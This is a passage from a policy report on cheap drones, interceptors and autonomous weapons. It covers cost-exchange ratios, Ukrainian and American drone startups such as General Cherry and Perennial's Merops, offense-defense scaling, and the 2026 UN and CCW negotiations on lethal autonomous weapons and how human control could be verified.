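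Horowitz's theory fits the record since 2022 best, because it explains why a cheap technology still spread slowly. Ukrainian developers took up AI guidance in 2023 and needed more than two years to bring it into wide use, even though their country was fighting an invasion. In that time Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, collected its 5 million frames and opened its purchasing to hundreds of companies. The United States has far more money, but the habits and bureaucracy that Steckler describes have slowed it.

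One war is limited evidence, though. Ukraine was short of soldiers and at risk of defeat, and a peacetime army might defend old habits that Ukraine's army had to give up. The modules are also the cheapest part of what Ukraine has built, so a state that bought them would still lack the rest.

Cheap autonomous weapons also help stronger states. Russia, like Ukraine, has adopted terminal guidance, which cancels part of Ukraine's gain. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that large numbers of cheap drones could help the industrial powers that can produce the most. China can make the drones and decide who else gets the parts.

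### Armed groups

Weapons that reach smaller states can then pass to armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues report that Iran has learned from the use of its Shahed designs in Ukraine and applied those lessons to systems it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

Other groups build their own drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But those reports appeared in 2025, after the attacks had multiplied, so they don't establish that such training caused the increase. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that people's skills, rather than knowledge of AI, have so far spread from war zones.

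One likely reason is that armed groups seldom need terminal guidance. A cartel whose opponents have few jammers can fly its drones by hand. If the police bought more jammers, the cartel would have the same reason as Ukraine to add terminal guidance, and it could afford to. If it did not mind hitting the wrong car, it could also skip much of the work that slows a careful army, such as labelling 5 million frames.

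### How small wars speed up the great powers

Smaller wars also influence the great powers. Horowitz told The New York Times that four years of fighting in Ukraine had "served as a laboratory for the world", according to The Indian Express. Kempkey and colleagues examine this idea for any war in which great powers do not fight each other, a category that includes Ukraine's despite its size. They divide the argument into two steps. The first is that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and the second is that this feeds an arms race between great powers and makes war between them more likely. They call the two steps "not equally secure".

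They consider the first step close to certain, and the Hornet is a good example. An American company developed its guidance system, Ukraine used it thousands of times, and operators launched one during a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026. Britain is helping to fund a Ukrainian military AI centre, and Ukraine has offered its allies footage from its drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*. On the other side, Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons and help each other evade sanctions.

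There is fairly good evidence that small wars affect what great powers buy, since Pentagon officials pointed to recent battlefields when they asked for $74 billion for drones and related systems. It is much less certain that such purchases make a great-power war more likely. Kempkey and colleagues raise the objection that arms races do not reliably cause wars, though they are most dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. Some of the spending might also have happened without Ukraine's example.

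Much depends on what lessons the great powers draw from the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks there ruinously expensive, which suggests that drones help the defender. A government that drew this lesson could buy many drones without giving its neighbours much reason to strike first. But planners in Beijing and Washington can also watch footage of Hornet drones hitting supply convoys far behind the front, which looks much less defensive.

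## Whether a small startup can erode a superpower's offensive edge

Drones similar to those that hit supply convoys can also hunt other drones, and small companies make some of the best-known of these interceptors. Supporters hope that a startup's interceptors could reduce a superpower's offensive edge, meaning its ability to carry out strikes that it can sustain and its opponent cannot prevent. If they are right, cheap weapons, which can fuel an arms race, could also calm one, because states would have less to fear from each other's attacks.

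The claim holds only if five things are true:

- A cheap system can stop some of the superpower's strikes, or threaten the ships, aircraft and bases it strikes from.
- A small company can design that system.
- Someone can make it in large numbers.
- Its makers can improve it faster than the superpower can counter it.
- A state will buy it and fit it into its defences.

Most of the evidence comes from two wars, both imperfect tests. Ukraine uses its interceptors against Russia, which has a superpower's nuclear arsenal but much weaker conventional forces than the United States. In the 2026 Iran war, the superpower itself used cheap interceptors against a weaker state's drones.

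### What it costs to stop a drone

An interceptor that misses half the time costs its owner twice its price for every drone it destroys:

cost per kill = interceptor price ÷ kill probability

The cost-exchange ratio compares that with what the attacker paid:

cost-exchange ratio = cost per kill ÷ price of the attacking weapon

The defender spends more than the attacker when the ratio of its cost per kill to the price of the attacker's drone is above 1. Suppose the attacker sends a $50,000 drone. A $4 million missile with a kill probability of 0.8 costs $5 million per kill, a ratio of 100. A $3,000 interceptor with a kill probability of 0.5 costs $6,000 per kill, a ratio of 0.12. The interceptor is less likely to hit, but the defender can try again. If there is time for three attempts and each is independent, the defender has an 87.5% chance of a kill for at most $9,000.

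The ratio excludes the cost of radars, launchers and crews, which favors cheap interceptors most. If these costs added $10,000 to every kill, the $3,000 interceptor's ratio would rise from 0.12 to 0.32, while the missile's would barely change.

The ratio also leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. In June 2025 Israel and the United States used very expensive interceptors against Iranian ballistic missiles. JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, estimates that the interceptors prevented $15 billion of property damage and saved Israel over $13 billion after costs. An interceptor can therefore be worth firing even when it costs much more than its target, as long as the defender has not run out of them.

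### How interception raises the attacker's costs

A defence can raise an attacker's costs without stopping every weapon. If the defender intercepts 90% of drones, the attacker must launch an average of ten for each one that arrives. At $50,000 per drone, each arrival costs $500,000. An interception rate of 80% multiplies the cost by five, and a rate of 95% multiplies it by twenty.

In the June 2025 war, Iran launched 574 medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel and hit populated areas about 57 times, according to JINSA's *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025). The missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion in total. That is roughly $2 million to $11.5 million per missile, but $18.4 million to $115 million per hit. Interception probably does not explain all of this tenfold difference, since some missiles may have failed or landed in open country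 without being intercepted.

C4ISRNET (2026) reported that Ukraine's air defences intercepted roughly 90% of Russian drones and 80% of cruise missiles in March 2026. In April Russia launched a record 6,663 drones, an average of 222 a night. If the 90% rate held, about 22 got through each night. Even at $50,000 apiece, the month's drones would have cost Russia about $333 million, and some were probably cheaper decoys. A year at that pace would cost about $4 billion, out of a defence budget of well over $100 billion.

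Ukraine has made each successful Russian strike far more expensive, but Russia can still afford the campaign. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to defeat Russia by "degrading its economic capacity", but the cost of lost drones alone will not do that. Ukraine benefits mainly because 200 drones a night do not reach their targets.

### When the interceptors run out

A defense can maintain a high interception rate only until it runs out of interceptors. Suppose a base has 40 missiles, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and fires one at each drone. If 40 drones attack, it stops 32 and 8 get through. If 100 attack, it still stops only 32, so 68 get through. At $50,000 per drone, the attacker's cost per arriving drone falls from $250,000 to about $74,000. Decoys can saturate a defense in this way just as armed drones can.

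The United States began the 2026 war with 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors, which cost $3.9 million each, and used about half of them in 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A new order takes about three and a half years to arrive. Army Times (2026), citing a CSIS estimate, reported that by late July the country had used about 65% of its Patriots and had fewer than 1,000 left. Crews fired many of them at ballistic missiles, which no cheap drone could have stopped, but they also fired hundreds at Iran's Shahed drones.

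Allies ran short too. JINSA estimates reported by Fox News suggest that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriots, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates about 75%. Israel let some cluster munitions through to save its better interceptors.

Iran's attacks killed American troops and badly damaged bases but did not reduce American and allied operations, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. The longer-term damage is to what the United States could do in another war. A country with few Patriot interceptors left has to think harder about sending aircraft to bases within range of enemy missiles. That weakens its offensive edge, but it took a state with a large arsenal of missiles and drones to do this.

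Patriot missiles alone could not protect Ukraine from drones for a week. If each missile had an 80% chance of destroying its target, stopping 222 drones a night would take about 278 missiles and cost over $1 billion. The roughly 600 missiles that Lockheed Martin made in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*, would last just over two nights.

### The prices on offer

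The best-known American alternative is Merops, whose interceptor costs about $15,000. *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Coyote, an older interceptor from the defence company Raytheon, costs roughly ten times as much. American fighter jets can also fire guided rockets at $20,000 to $30,000 a shot, according to IBTimes UK, plus the cost of flying the jet. Ukrainian interceptor drones typically cost $1,000 to $3,000.

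The ratios below assume a $50,000 Shahed, the top of the usual range, and two invented hit rates.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio if every shot hits | Ratio if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $3.9m | 78 | 156 |
| Coyote | About $150,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Guided rocket | $20,000–30,000 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptors | $1,000–3,000 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.04–0.12 |

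bne IntelliNews' *US deploys Merops interceptor drone system to Middle East conflict* notes that Patriot crews usually fire two missiles at each target, so the system may use more missiles per kill than its hit rate suggests.

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the United States comes out ahead on cost when it trades a Merops for a Shahed. That depends on how often the Merops hits. It breaks even at a 30% hit rate against a $50,000 Shahed and at 50% against a $30,000 one. RBC-Ukraine gives a Shahed's minimum price as $20,000, which would require a 75% hit rate. A $3,000 Ukrainian interceptor needs to hit only 10% of the time to break even against a $30,000 drone. The Pentagon had not published a success rate for Merops by May, so nobody outside it could check Driscoll's claim.

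Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026) reports cost exchanges as steep as 85 to 1 in Ukraine's favour. At the usual prices of $1,000 for an interceptor and $50,000 for a Shahed, the ratio would be 50 to 1 even if interceptors never missed, so 85 to 1 requires a more expensive target or a cheaper interceptor. Ukraine's advantage is still large on much more cautious assumptions.

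### Ukraine's interceptor makers

Three Ukrainian companies (SkyFall, Wild Hornets and General Cherry) and one joint project with Britain make most of Ukraine's Shahed-hunting drones. Wild Hornets began in 2023 as a volunteer group funded by donations, which suggests that a small organisation can design such a weapon.

General Cherry's Bullet, for example, is a jet-powered interceptor drone that can fly faster than 300 km/h and climb to 6,000 metres. A crew of four drives to a position, launches the drone and steers it towards a target that others have detected. The operator confirms the target through video goggles, and terminal guidance software completes the interception. Because a person approves the target, the Bullet is not an autonomous weapon when crews use it this way.

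General Cherry's co-founder, Stanislav Gryshyn, told C4ISRNET that the company could expand production to 100,000 drones a month. This is the company's own claim about its capacity, and it covers attack drones as well as interceptors. If it is roughly right, General Cherry is already a large manufacturer. A small company may be able to design a good interceptor, but making enough of them soon turns it into a large one.

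The company's results are impressive but hard to interpret. Gryshyn says the Bullet made 3,296 visually confirmed kills in February 2026, verified through a Ukrainian military system. Russia launched fewer long-range drones that month than its record of 6,663, set in April. If every kill was a long-range drone, this one interceptor model destroyed about half or more of those Russia launched. It is more likely that the count includes reconnaissance drones and other small targets, because three other designs were doing the same job.

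Ukraine bought these interceptors readily because it had no affordable alternative. Foreign buyers were slower. In August 2025 Ukraine offered to make its interceptors jointly with the United States, which declined. Ukraine also restricted exports until April 2026, when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced a plan to sell surplus weapons abroad. In March and April, General Cherry signed production deals with an American and a Croatian company. SkyFall, working through a British partner, won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance contest with an attack drone. A great power will evidently consider a small foreign company's drone, but the Pentagon had not opened a similar contest for interceptors.

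### Merops and the advantages of a rich founder

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded the company that makes Merops in 2023. It was called White Stork, then Project Eagle, and is now Perennial Autonomy. Schmidt hired engineers from Apple, SpaceX and Google, along with Will Roper, the former Air Force official who had warned of a "digital arms race with China". He planned to build attack drones until Ukrainians persuaded him that interceptors would be more useful.

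Ukrainian forces first used Merops in June 2024. In November 2025, an American general said that it accounted for 40% of all the Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine, by a conservative estimate. Merops had downed a little over 1,000 drones by then. If that was 40%, Ukraine had destroyed only about 2,500 Shaheds in 17 months, far fewer than the number of drones Russia launched in April 2026 alone. The general may have meant a shorter period or a particular area. By July 2026, Merops's German production partner, which has an obvious interest in a high count, said that Merops had downed more than 4,000 Russian drones.

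After the Iran war began on 28 February, the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days. At $15,000 each, they cost $195 million, about the price of 50 Patriot missiles. According to Fortune (2026), Perennial itself was to send most of the systems to the Middle East, which avoided taking any from Europe.

It is unclear how well they worked. Driscoll told Congress in April that they had protected American troops. But iPress.ua's *США вперше застосували в бою систему перехоплення дронів, випробувану в Україні* reports that in July an American official described a kill in Kuwait that week as the first time US forces had used Merops in combat. Both can be true only if Driscoll was counting something other than kills by American crews. Merops also failed a Romanian test in April because the target manoeuvred, and footage from June shows several interceptors missing a Russian drone.

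In May the Pentagon awarded Perennial a three-year contract worth up to $500 million, according to Defense News' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). That would buy at most about 33,000 Merops interceptors, enough to match five months of Russian launches at April's rate if none of the interceptors missed. The money also covers other products, including the Hornet, the attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines. The startup that helps Ukraine defend against Russian strikes is therefore also selling attack drones to the United States.

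By October the Army had made Merops a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Army's budget. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that this took 142 days. Driscoll said the Army's old process had 16 steps and could take two to seven years. Perennial deserves some of the credit, but few startups have a billionaire founder, a former Pentagon buyer on staff and a war creating urgent demand for their product.

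### The boats that pinned down a fleet

Ukraine came closest to removing part of a great power's offensive edge at sea. The Indian Express reported that Ukraine's remote-controlled boats kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet pinned down. In February 2024 Ukrainian sea drones sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov*. By then Russia had moved many of its ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to ports farther east.

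A Magura V5 boat reportedly cost around $250,000, and Ukrainian intelligence valued the *Ivanovets* at $60–70 million. If Ukraine had lost ten boats sinking the ship, they would have cost about 4% of what Russia lost.

However, the state did most of this work. Ukraine's military intelligence agency ran the Magura programme, and its security service ran the Sea Baby programme. The agencies set the requirements, planned the raids and supplied the operators, with help from private engineers and donors. Ukraine also relied on missiles, sinking the fleet's flagship with two of its own in April 2022 and later striking ships and a headquarters in Sevastopol with British and French cruise missiles. The sea drones needed satellite links, which foreign companies controlled.

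The effect has lasted for years, much longer than most advantages in drone warfare. A drone maker can change a radio or a program within weeks, but a navy cannot quickly replace a ship designed before explosive speedboats were a concern. Russia's easiest response was to keep its ships out of reach. It could no longer approach the Ukrainian coast freely, but it kept much of its ability to strike Ukraine because it could still fire cruise missiles from other parts of the Black Sea.

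### Startups that arm the superpower

SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, makes a cheap attack drone called LUCAS for the United States. HigherGov, a database of government contractors, lists the company as founded in September 2015 with fewer than 500 employees, so it is small but not new. LUCAS first saw combat in the Iran war, eight months after the Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025.

A small Pentagon team took apart an Iranian Shahed recovered in Ukraine and based SpektreWorks' drone on it, according to Jacobs in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*. Analysts believe the Shahed is itself a copy of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that attacks radars, according to CNA's *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*. If so, the design passed from Israel to Iran and then, through the war in Ukraine,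 to the United States, which has used its own version against Iran.

CNA puts the price of a LUCAS drone at about $35,000, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to mass produce attack drone used in Iran war* puts it at $55,000. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2 million or more, but it is faster and carries a much larger warhead. Officials credited LUCAS with contributing to an 83% fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. Many other American weapons were hitting the same launchers and factories, so the fall is weak evidence of what LUCAS achieved.

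The government owns the design, so it does not depend on SpektreWorks. The Pentagon has chosen five manufacturers to make about 300 LUCAS drones each per month. Their combined 1,500 would be less than a quarter of what Russia launched in April. According to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026), the Pentagon is also paying another company, Machina, $9 million to show that it can build LUCAS in robotic factories small enough to fit in shipping containers. If that works, American forces could make attack drones near the front.

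A successful weapons startup can end up supplying a superpower. Palmer Luckey and his partners founded Anduril, the maker of the Fury combat drone, in 2017. In June 2025 it raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion from investors who expect it to sell to the Pentagon, the world's largest buyer of weapons. A startup with an American customer that size has little reason to work against American power.

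Small companies do not naturally favour weak states. They sell to whoever can pay, and superpowers can pay the most.

### Whether larger numbers help the defender

Cheap production lets both sides use more drones, which could favour either side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the advantage of attack or defence changes as both sides spend more. They compare a defence to a wall. If the defender can afford to wall only half a border, the attacker goes around it. If both sides double their spending, the defender can close the gap, and then even a larger attack may fail.

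In the pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling, more weapons help the attacker find gaps when spending is low, but the attacker's extra weapons achieve little once spending is high enough for the defender to cover everything.

Missile defence probably never reaches the second stage. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model in which an attacker launches *A* missiles at a ship and the defender fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

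*QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose *P* is 0.8, *Q* is 1 and the defender always fires two interceptors per missile. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which means 0.4 hits from 10 missiles but 40 from 1,000. The ship is in much more danger in the second case, although both sides have increased their forces a hundredfold. Unlimited interceptors might in theory form a solid barrier around the ship, but they would get in each other's way.

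A defending drone could wait in the air, coordinate with its neighbours and attack a second target if another drone has dealt with the first. A large enough swarm might therefore close every gap in the defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call plausible but far from certain.

Cheap interceptors also let a defender change the ratio *D*/*A*. If each interceptor had a kill probability of only 0.5, firing five at each drone would let about 3% of drones through, slightly better than the two missiles above. At $3,000 each, the five would cost $15,000, still less than the drone. The strongest argument that a startup can strengthen a defence is that its interceptors are cheap enough to fire several at each drone. This argument is weaker if the misses share a cause, because fog or a new jammer that makes the first interceptor miss will probably make the other four miss too.

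Simulations in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) suggest that drones might defend better if they plan for intruders that respond intelligently, instead of only working out their own best routes. When the intruders could dodge, planning this way raised the defenders' success rate from 94.6% to 96.8%, so they failed about 40% less often. A small company could write software like this, though Allen works at a research laboratory with long-standing military funding.

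In the other simulation, from *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defending drones needed a minimum weapons range to be effective. When their range was shorter, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. Buying more drones that cannot get close enough to their targets may therefore waste money. Both results apply only to the simulated battles.

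Ukraine's defenses still have gaps. Two hundred interceptions a night leave about 22 failures, and interceptors guarding Kyiv cannot protect a power station in Odesa. A small country with only a few important sites may find it easier to build a nearly complete defense.

### How attackers respond

An attacker whose drones keep getting shot down will change them, most simply by making them faster. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185 km/h and a Merops interceptor at up to 280, so Merops can close a five-kilometre gap from behind in a little over three minutes. But Russia's jet-powered version, the Geran-3, can exceed 300 km/h. Merops can intercept it only from ahead or from the side, which leaves much less time to correct a mistake. Altman cites a Ukrainian weapons marketplace that describes Merops as fast enough to intercept the jet version, but the marketplace exists to help companies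 sell weapons.

Attackers can also jam the link between an interceptor and its crew, fly lower, manoeuvre or send more decoys. Merops can use its own sensors when it loses the link, which helps against jamming but not against a faster target.

A cheap interceptor can become much less effective and still cost less per kill than the drone it destroys. If a change to the Shahed cut interceptors' kill probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the cost per kill with a $3,000 interceptor would rise from $6,000 to $30,000, still less than a $50,000 drone. With Merops it would rise from $30,000 to $150,000, well above the drone's price. But the defender would need ten interceptors for each drone, or about 2,200 a night at April's rate, and enough crews to launch them. A shortage of trained crews might hurt Ukraine before the cost did. Gryshyn's company benefits from his argument that stopping 60 Shaheds at once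 requires $2,000 interceptors, but the arithmetic supports it.

The enemy can also copy a good idea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, found that neither side had gained a decisive edge from drones in Ukraine because each soon matched the other's innovations. It reported that commercial parts spread easily and that Russia copied innovations quickly. Ukraine could not fully match Russia's military drones, which need more specialised technology. So an enemy can most quickly copy the technology that a startup can buy off the shelf.

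A friendly superpower can also copy a startup's product. On 23 June 2026 the US Army opened a programme for a low-cost interceptor whose design it would own, so that it could hire any manufacturer to build it. Military Times interprets this as an attempt to avoid dependence on Perennial, which had signed its $500 million contract a month earlier. The programme may give the Army cheaper interceptors and reduce Perennial's influence.

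Supply is a further weakness. Steckler warns that finding alternatives to Chinese components and expanding production may be impossible once a major war has begun. China could therefore limit how many interceptors an American or Ukrainian startup makes, and would have good reason to if they were for Taiwan. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in small, specialised companies, including foreign ones, before a war starts, and to quickly drop those that fail.

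### What cheap interceptors cannot stop

The Shahed is an easy target by the standards of a superpower's arsenal. A Tomahawk flies at around 880 km/h, about three times as fast as a Merops interceptor. A ballistic missile falls towards its target at several times the speed of sound. Stealth aircraft are hard to detect, and an interceptor is useless if nobody knows where to send it. Ukraine stops most Russian cruise missiles, but it uses its whole air defence system to do so, including expensive missiles from its allies.

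No interceptor drone now in service would have prevented much of the American bombing of Iran. To do that, a startup would have to build an interceptor several times faster, with sensors that work at that speed, and its price would rise towards that of the missiles it was meant to replace.

Drones have limits as attackers too. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied their use in Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which many commentators had cited as proof that drones had revolutionised war. They found that drones did not by themselves give attackers the advantage, because air defences and jamming could defeat them. Drones also did not erase the difference between strong and weak armies, because using them well required expensive supporting systems and skilled people. They argue that a contest between hiding and finding has dominated air warfare since the 1960s. A Ukrainian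 pilot quoted by Lawfare gave the Gray Eagle, a large American drone, a 90% chance of being shot down by Russian defences.

Calcara and colleagues studied drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude for many hours. Their finding that drones are expensive to support applies less well to a three-foot interceptor, but their main point still holds. An interceptor needs radar to find its target, a network to pass on the warning and a trained crew in the right place, and a startup that sells only the drone does not supply them.

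Researchers have also found that a great power could rebalance a war fought with many drones by giving its local allies air defences, jammers and skilled personnel. Such help can also work against a superpower. Ukraine has had American and European help against Russia, and a small state facing the United States might hope for the same from China.

### What a startup can take away, and for how long

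A startup can take away the cheapest part of a superpower's offence, its slow, long-range attack drones. Ukraine's interceptor makers have helped to do this to Russia. The United States used to have few such drones, but it will have more as it builds LUCAS in large numbers. LUCAS has a propeller and an engine designed for efficiency instead of speed, so a country with plenty of $3,000 interceptors could probably shoot down many of them. If the Pentagon replaces some of its cruise missiles with drones like LUCAS to save money, more of its strikes will be vulnerable to cheap defences.

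A particular model's advantage may last only months, until the attacker makes a faster drone or a better jammer. But cheap interceptors as a group have been shooting down Shaheds since 2024, and they remained useful in 2026 because their makers kept changing them and defenders could afford many misses. The sea drones' effect has lasted longest, since Russia would need years to build a fleet suited to the new threat.

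None of these companies succeeded without government help. Ukraine's government bought its manufacturers' drones, told them what failed, and supplied the radar and crews. Perennial had Schmidt's money, an American contract, and Ukraine's front line for testing. A startup in a small country at peace would have few of these advantages and might not learn how well its interceptors worked until a superpower attacked.

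The superpower can buy the same protection. If Merops can stop the Shaheds, American crews can save their Patriots for ballistic missiles, and bases that were becoming too dangerous to use may be usable again. Cheap interceptors would help the United States keep bombing a weaker country from nearby, even if they began as a way for Ukraine to survive Russian bombing.

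## Treaties and smaller agreements that could slow the race

Cheap interceptors cannot end the arms race, because both sides can buy them. An agreement could do more to slow it if it changed what each government expects its rivals to do. In 2026, diplomats in Geneva agreed for the first time on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on whether rules about them should be binding.

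### What an agreement has to change

In the earlier example of the security dilemma, a state that could lose a war by being the only one to keep human approval had to be about 89% sure that its rival would keep it too for restraint to be the better choice. An agreement could give that state better evidence about its rival. It could also give early warning of cheating, which would reduce the harm from being deceived. If early warning raised the worst outcome from −6 to 0 and nothing else changed, the state would need to be only about 67% sure.

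If each state would most like to be the only one with automated weapons, an agreement can't rely on trust alone and must leave a state that cheats worse off. Suppose that being the only state to automate is worth 4 a year, mutual restraint is worth 3 and mutual automation is worth 2, and that the rival automates as soon as it discovers the cheating. Compared with keeping its word, the cheating state gains 1 a year until it is caught and loses 1 a year afterwards. Over ten years, it ends up 6 worse off if it is caught after two years, but 6 better off if it is caught after eight.

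### Why human control is hard to verify

American and Soviet negotiators could limit missile silos and bombers because satellites could count them. But satellites can't show whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack, because a software update could remove that requirement without changing how the drone looks.

Inspections would help only briefly. Suppose a state with 1,000 drones has secretly removed the approval step from 50 of them. Inspectors who examined the software in 59 drones chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But a state could pass the inspection honestly, then use a software update to remove the approval step from all 1,000 drones the next day.

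States also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from their code, since anyone who can read it can work out how to deceive the weapon. In September, Turkey said that the Geneva text should not require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

Inspectors could check a drone's software without reading the code by using its digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the software that changes if the software does. A matching fingerprint would show that the drone was running the version its owner had declared, though not that this version required approval. A military could also keep tamper-resistant logs of each approval at the ground station and show them to investigators after a disputed strike. Neither method would reveal a secret second fleet, and both need the owner's cooperation. Investigators can examine wreckage without that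 cooperation, as Ukrainian investigators have shown, but only after an attack.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years working on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. It adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

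Besides the definition, the states agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons, that complying with it takes human judgment and control, and that people remain accountable for the weapons' use. They also agreed on measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life. In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result". The American delegate said a shared definition had "long eluded us".

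Much had been cut from the draft text by the last day. The chair circulated a revised version on 3 September, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says the cuts included references to design and development, ethics and traceability. Brazil regretted that the text no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

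The most important omissions for an arms race probably concern changes to a weapon after its approval. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland had wanted a new legal review after modifications. These rules would have addressed software updates that take the human out of the loop. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modified systems.

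The ICRC's delegate said that the remaining text mostly restated general legal principles and did not give weapon makers and soldiers specific guidance. Turkey added that the word "must" in the text refers only to what each state is already obliged to do. A government could therefore endorse the whole text without changing any of its drones.

### From the October vote to the November compromise

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among the five opponents, so it may have supported the resolution or abstained.

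A year earlier, 156 states had backed a weaker resolution in the same committee. It asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly then adopted that resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support therefore held up when the request became stronger. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the opponents include several of the states best able to build the weapons.

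The CCW's Review Conference, which can start negotiations on a new protocol, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting such negotiations. Russia's objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations then rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, gives the word as "elaborate".

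The agreement came on 21 November. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for about a year by the time the experts make their recommendation.

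Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, up from 76 in September. Because the conference decides by consensus, these countries cannot overrule even a single country that objects.

### Why governments disagree

Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Russia has published no trials showing that the weapons reduce harm, though a well-tested one might hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. If each state decides for itself what control means, other states have no common standard to hold Russia to.

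The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the CCW the only optimal forum because it brings together the states developing the technology, and it objects to parallel talks in New York. Russia can also block a decision in the CCW by itself.

In September the United States left open the possibility of an instrument, but said that writing one would require a mandate of several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups, because states had not yet worked out how existing law applies to these weapons. These are real questions, and Norway, which wants negotiations to begin, also expects to need technical experts. But the United States voted against the October resolution and opposed a binding treaty in November. More time also suits the US government because it is asking Congress for $74 billion for drones and related systems.

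China's statement in September was brief. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and wanted the states to agree by consensus on what the group should do next. China has been more specific about what it would ban. In a position paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
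- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics in China's definition, hardly any real weapon qualifies. The Harpy looks for radars and does not attack indiscriminately. Russia's V2U carries a radio link through which an operator might be able to call off an attack. A manufacturer could exclude almost any drone by adding an off switch. China can therefore support a ban without giving up anything it is known to be building. In 2022 it used similar criteria to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

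Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian. It did not speak in the September debate on these weapons and has not prominently explained its position. A rule that a person must choose each target would fit Ukraine's stated policy, and would restrict Ukraine less than Russia if Russia is already testing drones that choose their own targets. That may partly explain its position, but following such a rule alone would be risky for Ukraine.

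Supporters of a treaty give different reasons for wanting one. Austria fears that a patchwork of national interpretations will weaken existing law. Human Rights Watch and its partners want rules in place before militaries come to depend on the weapons. The Philippines objects to leaving the matter mainly to the great powers, because the weapons affect everyone.

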